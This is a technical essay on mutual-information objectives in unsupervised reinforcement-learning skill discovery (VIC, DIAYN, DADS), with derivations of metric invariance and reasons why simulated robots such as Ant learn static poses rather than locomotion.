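# Why mutual information ignores distance, and why VIC, DIAYN and DADS can learn skills that barely move

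## What VIC, DIAYN and DADS maximise

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward, which a person has usually designed for one particular task. In unsupervised skill discovery, the agent has no such task. It practises many different behaviours so that some may be useful for later tasks. Three methods that recur in this literature are Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC, 2016), Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN, 2018) and Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS, 2019). All three reward the agent for behaviours that a learned model can tell apart, and they express that goal as maximising mutual information, a quantity from information theory.

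These methods are often tested on Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained DIAYN and DADS on Ant without any hint about which parts of the state mattered, and the robot learned to strike poses on the spot but not to walk. Distinct poses are enough for the training objective because a model can identify the skill from the robot's joint angles. This does not always happen. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) reported Ant skills that jumped and walked in curves. Still, *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), which presents a method built on DIAYN, describes it as a well-known weakness that skills can differ minimally and still fully optimise the objective, as long as the discriminator can distinguish them.

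### States, skills and information

A state s is a list of numbers that describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. In DIAYN's version of Ant, the list has 111 entries. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. Skill discovery adds another input to the policy, a label z, which can be one of N discrete values or a vector of real numbers. The training program typically draws z at random at the start of an episode (one run of the simulation) and keeps it fixed until the end. A skill is the policy with z held fixed.

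The entropy of the label, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), measures how uncertain an observer is about which skill is running. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, natural logarithms in nats. The conditional entropy H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the state. Mutual information is the difference between them, and one can write it in either direction:

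I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

The expression with H(Z) is the reverse form, and the expression with H(S) is the forward form. They are always equal, but they require different learned models, and DADS differs from VIC and DIAYN in which model it learns.

Suppose there are four equally likely skills, so H(Z) is 2 bits. If no two skills ever share a state, the state identifies the skill, H(Z|S) is zero, and the mutual information is 2 bits. Now let two of the skills visit exactly the same states. Half the time the state still identifies the skill, and half the time it leaves two equally likely skills, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. H(Z|S) is therefore 0.5 bits, and the mutual information falls to 1.5 bits. With four skills, it can never exceed 2 bits. These values are the same whether the skills' states are a millimetre or a kilometre apart.

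The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)], measures how badly a distribution q approximates a distribution p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

### A bound that a computer can evaluate

To compute H(Z|S) one needs p(z|s), the true probability that skill z was running, given that the agent is in state s. Nobody has this probability, since it depends on everything the policy and the physics do under every skill. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, dealt with the same difficulty for noisy communication channels by putting a trained model q(z|s) in place of the unknown distribution:

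I(S;Z) = H(Z) + E[log p(z|s)]

= H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)] + E[KL(p(·|s)‖q(·|s))]

≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)]

Here E averages over skills and the states they visit. The last step drops the KL term, which cannot be negative, leaving a lower bound on the mutual information called the variational bound. In skill discovery, the model q(z|s) is the discriminator, which predicts the skill from the state. If the discriminator in the four-skill example gives the right label a probability of 0.85 every time, the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.85, or about 1.77 bits, and the missing 0.23 bits are the KL term. Training the discriminator closes that gap, and training the policy makes the skills easier to recognise, so both updates raise the bound.

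Evaluating the bound requires the entropy of the variable being guessed, which is often unknown, as *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) explains. For skill labels, the designer can choose the distribution p(z) and then knows H(Z) exactly. Before VIC, *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) applied the bound to reinforcement learning, with sequences of actions in place of the later methods' skills. It kept the vocabulary of communication, in which the environment encodes the actions into a resulting state and q decodes them.

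### VIC: recognisable by where it ends

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, call their skills options. An option is a policy with a special action that terminates it, and only the state in which it terminates, s_f, counts. The objective is the mutual information between the option and that final state, given the starting state s₀:

I(Z;s_f|s₀) = H(Z|s₀) − H(Z|s₀,s_f)

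Applying the variational bound and reading off the contribution of a single episode gives the reward:

r = log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀)

*Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) describes the training loop. The agent starts in s₀, draws an option from p(z|s₀), and follows it until the option terminates in s_f. The program then adjusts the discriminator towards the option the agent followed, computes r, and updates the policy with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It also uses r to update the prior p(z|s₀), so that the agent draws successful options more often. The next option begins where the last one stopped.

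In the simplest experiment, the agent moved about a two-dimensional grid with 30 options, a fixed uniform prior, and a 20% chance at every step of a push in a random direction. The reward was therefore log 30 + log q, with a maximum of log 30, about 3.4 nats, when the discriminator was certain and right. The options learned to travel to different, localised parts of the grid. This is the desired behaviour, but the state in a grid world is just the agent's position, so skills can only be distinguished by where the agent is. In Ant, the agent also has joints, so skills can differ in their joint positions without the agent travelling anywhere.

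Gregor and colleagues present the objective as a form of empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its own future. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, traces the concept to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005. Earlier versions measured the information between a sequence of actions, fixed in advance, and the state that followed. VIC's options can react to what happens on the way, and in a noisy world this matters a great deal: in a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, agents that committed to their actions blindly could reach the equivalent of 4.7 states reliably, against 45.9 for agents that watched where they were going. These figures come from exponentiating the mutual information in nats, which turns it into an approximate count of the states an agent can reach at will. (They also come from a second version of VIC, which treats the actions themselves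 as options. Kwon later showed that its reward is biased when the environment is random.)

Counting reachable states does not measure how spread out they are. If two options end in similar states that the discriminator can still separate reliably, both count in full. Gregor and colleagues write that two options leading to very similar states should not be seen as different, but their example has two options that lead to the *same* state, which is the only case in which the formula merges them completely.

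VIC was also hard to train. The version with explicit options worked with a linear model and a few options, but failed when Gregor and colleagues switched to neural networks. They got it working by keeping the reward fixed while they trained the policy and keeping the policy fixed while they updated the reward, but with continuous options only some runs succeeded.

### DIAYN: recognisable at every step

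Eysenbach and colleagues score every state the agent visits, where VIC scores only the last. They also add terms for the actions A:

F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

= H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

The term I(A;Z|S) enters with a minus sign because skills should be recognisable from states and not from actions. An onlooker cannot tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup does not move. After cancellation, the objective contains the familiar reverse form of mutual information plus the randomness of each skill's actions. With the discriminator q(z|s) in place of p(z|s), the reward at each step is

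r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

and the learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, supplies the action-entropy term through its own built-in bonus for acting randomly, to which Eysenbach and colleagues give a weight of 0.1.

At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill z from a uniform distribution over the skills. The agent then acts under that z and receives a reward for each state it visits. The reward is higher when the discriminator assigns a higher probability to z given that state. Soft actor-critic updates the policy using these rewards, and the discriminator trains on the visited states with z as the correct label.

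DIAYN keeps its prior over skills fixed, whereas VIC learns its prior. Eysenbach and colleagues found that a learned prior comes to favour the skills that are already diverse, so only those receive further training. When they re-implemented VIC's learned prior, the effective number of skills, exp(H(Z)), dropped by a factor of ten.

With 50 skills, the reward at each step is 0 when the discriminator guesses at chance level and log 50, about 3.9 nats, when it is certain and correct. An episode can last 1,000 steps. The term −log p(z) is constant here, so it does not affect which skill is more recognisable. Eysenbach and colleagues keep it because it makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator beats chance; without it, the best strategy would be to end the episode as soon as possible. The reward therefore favours staying alive and recognisable, so a robot that takes up an unmistakable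 pose at once and holds it to the end collects close to the maximum.

The DIAYN paper acknowledges that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable, but doesn't make them meaningfully diverse. Its proposed remedy is to include action entropy in the objective. A skill that acts randomly but must stay recognisable needs to keep some distance from other skills, or its randomness will carry it into their states. The entropy term is the only part of the objective that might push skills apart.

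Eysenbach and colleagues analyse a square grid with two skills and endless episodes. If each skill wanders over its own half of the grid, the skill can always be identified from the state, and the mutual information reaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The proof of that step uses only the fact that the skills share no states. An agent that pushes against a wall in this grid stays where it is, so two skills that stand still in neighbouring cells along the edge would also reach log 2. The two solutions differ in action entropy. Standing still takes one fixed action, with an entropy of zero, while wandering over half the grid allows nearly free choice among four moves, with an entropy of almost log 4, or 1.39 nats. At the weight of 0.1 used in the experiments, wandering earns a bonus of about 0.14 nats per step. The entropy bonus therefore works in the grid, but it directly rewards random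 action, and the skills cover distance only because random moves in a grid carry the agent to other cells.

The same paper lists the lack of a hand-designed distance metric as an advantage of the objective, but later authors found that ignoring distance can lead to skills that barely move.

### DADS: recognisable by the next move

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, wanted skills whose results are easy to predict, so that a planner could later string them together. They maximise the information between the skill and the next state s′, given the current state s, and they use the forward form:

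I(s′;z|s) = H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,z)

In DADS, the skills should produce varied transitions as a group, but each skill's transitions should be predictable. Sharma and colleagues replace the discriminator with a skill-dynamics model q(s′|s,z), which predicts the next state from the current state and the skill. The same KL divergence argument as before gives a lower bound, the average of log[q(s′|s,z)/p(s′|s)].

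The denominator p(s′|s), the probability of the transition when the skill is unknown, is a new difficulty. Sharma and colleagues estimate it by drawing L alternative skills z₁, …, z_L from the prior and averaging the model's predictions under them. The reward becomes

r = log[q(s′|s,z) / Σᵢ q(s′|s,zᵢ)] + log L

A transition earns a high reward if the model gives it high probability under the skill that was running and low probability under the alternatives. For continuous skills, the sum runs over L = 500 skills. For discrete skills, it runs over all of them, so the reward has the same kind of upper limit as in DIAYN. With 20 skills, it cannot exceed log 20, about 3 nats.

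With this approximation, the DADS objective is no longer strictly a lower bound on the mutual information. Sharma and colleagues show in an appendix that replacing p(s′|s) with any model gives an inequality in the opposite direction, so the quantity the policy maximises can exceed the true mutual information. Drawing the alternative skills from the prior also assumes that every skill is equally likely in any given state. Sharma and colleagues defend this assumption for locomotion, where a skill should be usable from anywhere, and report that the approximation works satisfactorily in practice.

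On Ant, each round of DADS training starts by collecting 2,000 steps of new experience in 200-step episodes. Each episode uses one skill, so a round covers about ten skills. The skill-dynamics model then trains for 32 gradient steps to predict the observed transitions. Finally, the program computes the rewards, and soft actor-critic updates the policy for 128 steps.

In their implementation, Sharma and colleagues standardise the changes s′ − s that the model predicts, using the batch's average and standard deviation. Halving every change in a batch would therefore leave the model's targets the same, which is directly relevant to the poses.

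*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of methods that build long behaviours from shorter ones, groups VIC, DIAYN and DADS together because each makes skills distinguishable by their effects on the environment. The three differ in which effects they measure and when they reward the agent.

| Method | States that enter | Form of mutual information | Model trained alongside the policy | When the reward arrives |
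|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | Final state, given the initial state | Reverse | Discriminator that guesses the skill from the initial and final states | Once, when the option terminates |
| DIAYN | Every state visited, one at a time | Reverse, plus action entropy | Discriminator that guesses the skill from a single state | At every step |
| DADS | Next state, given the current state | Forward, conditional on the current state | Skill-dynamics model that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill | At every step |

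## Why mutual information does not register distance

A robot trained with DIAYN can get as much reward for holding a recognisable pose as for walking somewhere recognisable, because mutual information does not depend on the distances between states. If we give every state a new description, and no two states share one, the mutual information between states and skills stays the same, even if the new descriptions change those distances. This property is called metric invariance, a metric being a rule that gives the distance between any two states.

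Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, state that I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z) for any invertible f, and conclude that mutual information is invariant to the distance an agent travels. The equation is a theorem, but the conclusion about distance needs a further premise about what the agent's body and surroundings allow.

### The proof

Let f be an invertible function that maps each state s to a new description t = f(s). For example, f could convert positions from metres to millimetres, or it could divide Ant's horizontal position by a thousand and leave its joint angles unchanged.

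The result follows from the reverse form, H(Z) − H(Z|S). Since s and t determine each other, an observer who knows t can infer exactly as much about the skill as one who knows s. So p(z|t) = p(z|s) for every state, and H(Z|T) = H(Z|S). H(Z) does not involve the states, so I(T;Z) = I(S;Z).

In the forward form, H(S) − H(S|Z), distance does seem to play a part, so it is worth watching it drop out. Suppose the states have probability densities, p(s) for all skills together and p(s|z) for one skill. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when f changes volumes. Let J(s) be the factor by which f enlarges a tiny volume around s. (It is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which one computes from the partial derivatives of f.) The same probability now fills J(s) times as much space, which gives

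p(t) = p(s)/J(s) and p(t|z) = p(s|z)/J(s).

Put these into the definition of mutual information, with E averaging over skills and dt = J(s) ds:

I(T;Z) = E ∫ p(t|z) log[p(t|z)/p(t)] dt

= E ∫ [p(s|z)/J(s)] · log{[p(s|z)/J(s)] / [p(s)/J(s)]} · J(s) ds

= E ∫ p(s|z) log[p(s|z)/p(s)] ds

= I(S;Z)

The Jacobian factor cancels in two places. Inside the logarithm, it divides both densities, so it drops out of their ratio. Outside the logarithm, it divides the remaining density and cancels with the J(s) from the change of variables. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004) give this argument in an appendix to *Estimating Mutual Information*, among facts they call well known.

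A skill that holds perfectly still puts all its probability on a single point, so its distribution has no density. The theorem still holds, because it does not depend on densities. *Beyond Normal* (2023), a benchmark of methods for estimating mutual information, proves it for any continuous one-to-one function by cutting the state space into cells. Such a function maps each cell to a new cell with the same probability, and mutual information depends only on those probabilities. The new description of the state can have more numbers than the old one, as in the version of the theorem in *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024). For example, replacing a joint angle with its sine and cosine does not change the mutual information.

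VIC and DADS condition on a state, and the cancellation holds for each value of that state, so the result applies to them too. DIAYN adds a term for the randomness of the actions, which also stays the same because re-encoding the states does not change the actions.

The theorem does not cover functions that discard information, such as the x-y prior. This prior gives the learned model only the robot's horizontal position, so different poses at the same position get the same description. This can change which skills score well. Multiplying the horizontal position by a million discards nothing, so it cannot change which skills score well as long as the program computes the mutual information exactly.

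### What scaling does to entropy

For continuous states, the H(S) in the forward form is the differential entropy, h(S) = −∫ p(s) log p(s) ds. Unlike mutual information, it does depend on scale:

h(f(S)) = h(S) + E[log J(S)]

Multiplying one coordinate of the state S by a constant a adds log|a| to the differential entropy h(S). Switching one coordinate from metres to millimetres therefore raises h(S) by log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, though the robot does nothing new. The conditional entropy h(S|Z) rises by the same amount, so the mutual information, h(S) − h(S|Z), does not change.

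The exact mutual information is the same in both forms, even though h(S) in the forward form looks like a direct reward for spreading out. Park, Lee and colleagues note that methods based on the forward form explicitly maximise state entropy, and that this helps to diversify skills in practice. If so, the help must come from how those methods estimate and optimise the two terms.

### Eight poses and eight places

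Suppose a robot has eight equally likely skills, and the discriminator reads a single number from the state. The skills could be eight poses, and the number the angle of one joint. Neighbouring poses are 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) apart, so all eight span about 20 degrees, and the angle varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.005 radians. Or the skills could be eight places along a track, and the number the robot's position. Neighbouring places are 10 metres apart, so all eight span 70 metres, and the position varies around its target with a standard deviation of 1 metre.

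The gap between neighbours is ten times the noise in both cases. With Gaussian noise, the halfway point between two neighbours is five standard deviations from each, so the best possible discriminator makes a mistake about once in two million guesses. The mutual information is about two millionths of a bit below log 8, which is 3 bits or 2.08 nats. It is the same in both cases because multiplying the angles by 200 metres per radian turns the distribution of poses into the distribution of places, noise included, and rescaling doesn't change mutual information.

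The forward form gives the same answer. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²), which is 2.05 bits for one place and −5.60 bits for one pose (differential entropy, unlike ordinary entropy, can be negative). For all eight skills together, it is 5.05 bits for the places and −2.60 bits for the poses. The entropies differ greatly between the two robots, but subtracting the entropy for one skill from the entropy for all eight gives 3 bits in both cases.

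A real robot has more than one joint, which makes small differences easier to recognise. Ant has eight joint angles. If neighbouring skills differ in all eight, and each angle has independent noise of 0.005 radians, a gap of about 0.018 radians (one degree) in each joint is enough to keep the ratio at ten.

### Saturation

The values below follow from the Gaussian model when the noise is fixed and the gap varies. Each row describes two robots.

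| Gap divided by noise | Gap between poses (noise 0.005 rad) | Gap between places (noise 1 m) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 rad | 1 m | 1.26 bits |
| 2 | 0.01 rad | 2 m | 2.09 bits |
| 4 | 0.02 rad | 4 m | 2.85 bits |
| 6 | 0.03 rad | 6 m | 2.99 bits |
| 10 | 0.05 rad | 10 m | 3.00 bits |
| 20 | 0.10 rad | 20 m | 3.00 bits |

At fixed noise, mutual information increases with the distance between skills until they are recognisable, then saturates. Widening the gap from one to two units of noise adds 0.83 bits, while widening it from ten to twenty adds two millionths of a bit. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on skills proposed by a language model, mentions this familiar problem in passing, noting that objectives based on a discriminator can saturate and yield behaviours that differ only subtly.

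The state entropy h(S) stops growing at the same point. Once the skills no longer overlap, it equals log 8 plus the entropy of the noise, however far apart the skills are. Differential entropy depends on how much space the probability fills, and moving two separate regions further apart does not make either of them larger.

### Invariance, the ceiling and the sensitivity of KL divergence

Metric invariance is one of three facts that discussions of static skills often confuse. It concerns two descriptions of the same behaviour, and it holds whether skills are discrete or continuous, and whether they are easy or hard to tell apart. In the top row of the table, the skills overlap heavily, but the poses and the places still get the same score.

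With discrete skills, mutual information cannot exceed H(Z), however the states are encoded. A designer can raise this ceiling by adding skills. Sharma and colleagues experimented with up to 128 discrete skills, which puts the ceiling at 7 bits. Even that many skills can each have a distinct pose without having to travel. If poses are spaced 0.05 radians apart, 128 of them along a single joint would cover more than a full turn, but two joints can hold a grid of 12 by 11 poses, which is 132, and neither joint has to move through more than 0.55 radians.

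The third fact is that KL divergence can be large even when two distributions lie very close together. Mutual information is a KL divergence between the joint distribution p(s,z) and the product p(s)p(z), which would equal the joint if skills and states were unrelated. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) centres its criticism on this property. For two Gaussians with equal noise, the KL divergence is ½(gap/noise)², where the gap is the distance between their means and the noise is their standard deviation. This is 50 nats for both the neighbouring poses and the neighbouring places. As the noise approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit for any nonzero gap. A Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, would be 0.05 radians for the poses and 10 metres for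 the places.

Ozair and colleagues trained neural networks to summarise images by maximising the information that one view of a scene carries about another. They argue that a single discernible difference is enough to optimise this objective. In a video with many objects, for example, a network that tracks only a few of them can already pick out the correct next frame from a random selection, so representing the rest adds little to the objective. Similarly, if a knee angle already identifies the skill in Ant, the robot's position does not need to vary for the skill to be recognised.

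Their criticism needs qualifying, because KL divergence is sensitive to small differences only if the noise is smaller still. For example, two places 5 centimetres apart, with 1 metre of noise, have a KL divergence of only about 0.001 nats.

They also raise the statistical objection that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information estimated from n samples cannot exceed log n. This limit matters a great deal for video, where successive frames share a lot of information, but much less here. Eight skills allow at most 3 bits, and the limit reaches 3 bits with only eight samples, so a shortage of data does not explain why a set of poses scores as high as a set of walks.

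### What the dynamics must allow

Metric invariance alone does not prove that a robot can score as well by posing as by walking. It concerns different descriptions of the same policy, but posing and walking are different policies. To apply it to them, there must be a policy whose states are a scaled-down copy of the walking states for each skill, with the noise scaled down too. The physics determines whether such a policy exists. The requirement is looser with discrete skills, because any set of behaviours that a discriminator rarely confuses will score close to the maximum.

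Mutual information rewards distance when noise hides small movements. Suppose a drone's state is just its position, and wind blows it about by a metre however it flies. Eight hovering points 5 centimetres apart would give about 0.009 bits of information. To get close to 3 bits, the skills have to be several metres apart, though gaps wider than about six metres add almost nothing. VIC's grid world is similar, because its random pushes would make options that end in adjacent cells hard to tell apart.

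A world can also have too few distinguishable outcomes for all the skills. *Direct then Diffuse* (2021), whose method adjusts the number of skills during training, analyses an agent that must assign N skills to M states. With two states and three equally likely skills, at least two skills have to share a state. The mutual information then reaches at most 0.92 bits, below the ceiling of 1.58 bits for three skills. Dropping one skill raises the maximum to 1 bit. If an environment offered only a handful of recognisable poses, a large set of skills would need other outcomes to remain distinguishable, and the agent might have to travel to reach them.

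Ant can hold many different poses by varying its joint angles, and if it moves little it can also keep its fluctuations small, which the drone cannot do. Park and colleagues (2022) include the premise when they state that the objective can reach its maximum with small state differences *as long as* different skills lead to even marginally different final states. Poses can therefore score as high as walks, but that does not explain why training should end with poses.

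The example has to change for DADS, because its objective is conditional on the current state. If a robot stands perfectly still in one of eight distinct poses, the current state already reveals the skill, so the next state adds nothing and the exact conditional mutual information is zero. Small movements can still satisfy the objective, such as eight different twitches from the same pose instead of eight different strides. The reward that Sharma and colleagues implemented is more lenient, because it compares the skill with alternatives that may never visit the current state. If the dynamics model predicts that the other seven skills would move towards their own poses, standing still becomes distinctive and can earn a reward.

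### Continuous skills

For continuous skills, Park and colleagues mainly used labels made of two real numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The ceiling H(Z) on mutual information then disappears, because a real number can carry unlimited information.

Suppose a skill with continuous label z sets a joint angle to exactly s = εz, where ε is a constant. An observer who can distinguish a thousand values of the angle learns up to about 10 bits about the label, and one who can distinguish a million learns up to about 20. Without noise, the angle can be measured to any precision, so the mutual information between label and angle is infinite, whether ε is one radian or a millionth of a radian. The same is true of any one-to-one map from continuous labels to states.

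Noise with standard deviation σ makes the information finite. If s = εz + noise, with Gaussian noise, then each coordinate of the skill contributes

I = ½ log(1 + ε²/σ²)

As before, only the ratio of movement to noise counts. But this expression never saturates. With two coordinates it gives 4.6 nats at a ratio of 10 and 6.0 nats at a ratio of 20, and every further doubling adds about 2 bits. At fixed noise, the true mutual information would go on rewarding larger movements for ever. (It would reward halving the noise just as much.)

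The trained objective does not go on for ever, because of how the discriminator represents its guess. In the version of continuous DIAYN that Park and colleagues analyse, q(z|s) is a Gaussian whose mean μ(s) comes from a neural network and whose variance is 1 in each of the d coordinates. For a standard normal prior, in nats,

H(Z) = (d/2) log(2πe) = (d/2) log(2π) + d/2

log q(z|s) = −(d/2) log(2π) − ½‖z − μ(s)‖²

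Adding the first line to the average of the second gives the variational bound:

H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)] = d/2 − ½ E‖z − μ(s)‖² ≤ d/2

The squared error cannot be negative, so the bound is at most d/2 nats, which it reaches when the network predicts every label exactly. A network that ignores the state and always outputs zero has an average squared error of d, which makes the bound zero. With two-dimensional skills, the agent can therefore raise the bound from 0 to at most 1 nat.

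In the noisy example, the best network has a squared error of 1/(1 + ε²/σ²) per coordinate. For two coordinates, the bound is 0.990 nats when ε/σ is 10 and 0.998 when it is 20. Doubling the movement therefore raises the bound by only 0.007 nats, while the true mutual information rises by 1.38. The bound saturates for continuous skills too, but unlike with discrete skills, the cap comes from fixing the discriminator's variance at 1. If the discriminator also learned its variance, its bound in this example could match the true mutual information and keep growing.

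### Where trained models depart from exact invariance

The proof applies to exact mutual information, which no training program computes. The variational bound is also invariant only if the discriminator can undo any re-encoding. Real networks may not be able to, because they have limited size, limited training and a bias toward smooth functions.

For the eight skills, the correct discriminator's log-odds between two neighbouring skills (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) change with a slope equal to the gap divided by the square of the noise. This slope is 10 per metre for places and 2,000 per radian for poses. A network that reads raw metres and radians therefore has to learn a function 200 times as steep to recognise the poses, even though the information is identical. This should disfavour small movements, at least early in training. However, Ozair and colleagues warn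 that powerful networks can learn to exaggerate small differences, as a steep function does.

Other ways of estimating mutual information have the same weakness. Kraskov and colleagues discuss kernel density estimation, which replaces every data point with a Gaussian of fixed width. As the width shrinks to zero, the estimated mutual information diverges, and as the width grows, the estimate falls to zero. The width acts as a length scale, which true mutual information does not have. Leung, Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Towards Robust Scale-Invariant Mutual Information Estimators*, found that two popular estimators, one based on nearest neighbours and one on a neural network, give different estimates when one variable is multiplied by a constant. Neither paper covers skill discovery, but a discriminator is also a fitted model, so it is probably sensitive to scale unless something corrects for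 it.

One could exploit this sensitivity by deliberately limiting the discriminator's slope. A Lipschitz constraint does this by preventing a learned function's outputs from differing by more than the distance between its inputs. Suppose there are two skills, and their log-odds may change by at most 1 per metre or per radian. If the skills reach places 10 metres apart, the discriminator can assign the correct skill a probability of 0.993, and the reward is 0.69 nats, close to the maximum of log 2. If they reach poses 0.05 radians apart, the probability is at most 0.506 and the reward is about 0.01 nats. The reward now depends on distance, but only because someone has chosen to count a metre and a radian as equal.

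Park and colleagues tried this Lipschitz constraint on continuous DIAYN in Ant, using spectral normalisation, which rescales a network's weights to limit its slope. It did not produce large movements. They explain that DIAYN's objective does not necessarily push the network's outputs further apart. A two-dimensional label drawn from a standard normal distribution has an average length of about 1.25, so the outputs only need to spread over a few units to match the labels. The constraint means that the states have to spread by a similar amount, but because of the d/2 cap, spreading further brings no more reward.

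Park and colleagues also rescaled the inputs before training on the locomotion robots, standardising each state variable by its mean and standard deviation over 10,000 episodes of random actions. Switching from metres to millimetres then has no effect, even on an imperfect network. But standardising introduces its own metric, in which one unit is the typical variation under random actions. An Ant acting randomly moves its legs a lot and presumably does not get far, so ten metres would count as many units and a large swing of a knee as one or two. If anything, that should make travel easier for a smooth network to recognise, but DIAYN still learned poses.

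Two design choices in DADS have opposing effects. Its dynamics model predicts the change in the state with a mixture of four Gaussians, and Sharma and colleagues fix the covariance of each one to the identity matrix. The model therefore assumes noise of one unit in every coordinate, however precise the robot's movements are. On its own, this would give the robot a strong incentive to move, because changes much smaller than one unit would be hard to tell apart. But DADS also standardises the changes in each batch, so one unit is the typical size of the robot's current movements and shrinks if they all shrink.

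If two skills change one coordinate by exactly +a and −a at every step, standardisation turns those changes into +1 and −1. With unit-variance Gaussians centred on those values, the reward is log 2 − log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.57 nats, whether a is a millimetre or a metre. The exact mutual information is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the reward approaches it as the skills differ in more coordinates. With four, the shortfall is below 0.001 nats.

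DADS thus keeps the part of metric invariance that matters most for small movements, since shrinking everything by the same factor does not change its reward, but uneven changes do affect it. If one skill out of twenty starts making large movements, it increases the standard deviation of every coordinate it moves in. The model then barely distinguishes the other nineteen in those coordinates, though the exact information about them has not changed.

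## Why training settles on small movements

If recognisable poses and recognisable walks score equally well, training could just as easily end in walks. The objective's indifference to distance can't explain a preference for stillness. The full argument for static-skill collapse needs three premises:

1. Once a discriminator can tell the skills apart, the objective does not depend on how far they move.
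2. The robot has enough small behaviours that a discriminator can tell apart, at least one for each skill.
3. Something about training favours these small behaviours over larger ones.

Metric invariance and saturation establish premise 1, but premise 2 depends on the robot's body. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* that more complex agents have many more ways for skills to differ without being meaningful as behaviour. Ant easily meets premise 2, but a drone in gusty wind may not.

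Authors often leave premise 3 unstated. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024), for example, says that simple, static skills can satisfy the objective, which leaves agents unmotivated to explore more complex behaviour. This explains why a robot that already has eight clear poses keeps them, since no other behaviour would earn more reward, but not why it learned poses in the first place. A robot that had learned eight clear walks would have just as little incentive to stop walking.

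Four things could explain why training settles on poses: they are easier to learn, they are more predictable, they become recognisable sooner, and they keep the robot in states the discriminator has already been trained on. More than one may apply in the same training run.

### Ease

Park and colleagues argue that because the objective has infinitely many optima, training will converge to whichever is easiest to reach, usually a set of simple, static skills. They call such skills "lower-hanging fruit".

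Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many small changes, which suggests why the robot learns poses first. A slight constant bias in one motor's command shifts a joint angle almost at once, and the discriminator can use that shift. Walking requires several legs to push in the right order, so a small change towards a gait may hardly move the body. The robot's position is little use to the discriminator until the legs are largely coordinated.

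Božić and colleagues provided some evidence when they retrained DIAYN with 50 skills on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. The skills held static positions for whole episodes, sometimes with the robot on its back, and the discriminator's loss suggested that the discriminator had learned to identify the skills. Any policy could reach these positions from the start, and an untrained one could flip the robot over by accident. Moving forwards or backwards was much harder to learn.

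Eysenbach and colleagues reported Half Cheetah skills that ran in both directions. Božić and colleagues used the same training settings and checked their code against the original, but were surprised that none of their 50 skills did anything comparable. Static skills may therefore be more likely because they are easier to learn, but they are not inevitable.

### Predictability

A robot that stands still produces nearly the same state at every step, so 200 steps give the discriminator 200 nearly identical examples. A walking robot moves its joints through a whole stride, and the discriminator has to recognise the skill at every point in it. Two walks in different directions may share all their joint angles. With unlimited data and a flexible enough discriminator, this difference would not matter as long as each state belonged to only one skill. Rewarding predictability can therefore favour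 still poses over walking while the discriminator is imperfect, mostly early in training.

Walks can become easier to tell apart over time even though walking also accumulates errors. Suppose two skills walk in opposite directions at 1 centimetre per step, with an independent random error of 5 centimetres (standard deviation) at each step. After t steps, their average positions are 2t centimetres apart, while the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 5√t centimetres. The ratio of gap to noise is 0.4√t, which is 0.9 after 5 steps, 4 after 100 and 5.7 after 200. The disadvantage of walking is that the skills take many steps to become easy to tell apart.

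In the reverse form, the label has to be predictable from the state, but the path can be unpredictable. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) plotted a trained discriminator for a point moving in a maze. The discriminator divided the maze into regions, and a skill only had to enter its own region to get the maximum reward. They note that this, combined with a bonus for random actions, leads to erratic movement within each region.

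DADS is different because its model has to predict the next state. A slow, steady movement is probably easier to predict than a stride, in which a small error in timing changes when a foot hits the ground. Predictability may therefore favour small movements throughout DADS training. DADS does not favour complete stillness, because a robot frozen in a distinct pose provides no new information about its skill.

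### Time

DIAYN rewards the agent at every step, so skills that separate early collect more reward. Take a toy case with eight equally likely skills and 200-step episodes. The reward per step is 0 until the skills separate, and log 8, or 2.08 nats, once the discriminator can identify them with certainty. Suppose that a set of poses separates after 5 steps and a set of walks after 50:

- Poses: (200 − 5) × log 8 ≈ 405 nats
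- Walks: (200 − 50) × log 8 ≈ 312 nats

Both the poses and the walks are perfectly recognisable by the end of an episode, but DIAYN's objective averages over all the states in the episode. The poses average 2.03 nats per step, 30% more than the 1.56 for the walks, because they spend more steps in states that identify the skill. Metric invariance still holds, because relabelling distances would not change either number.

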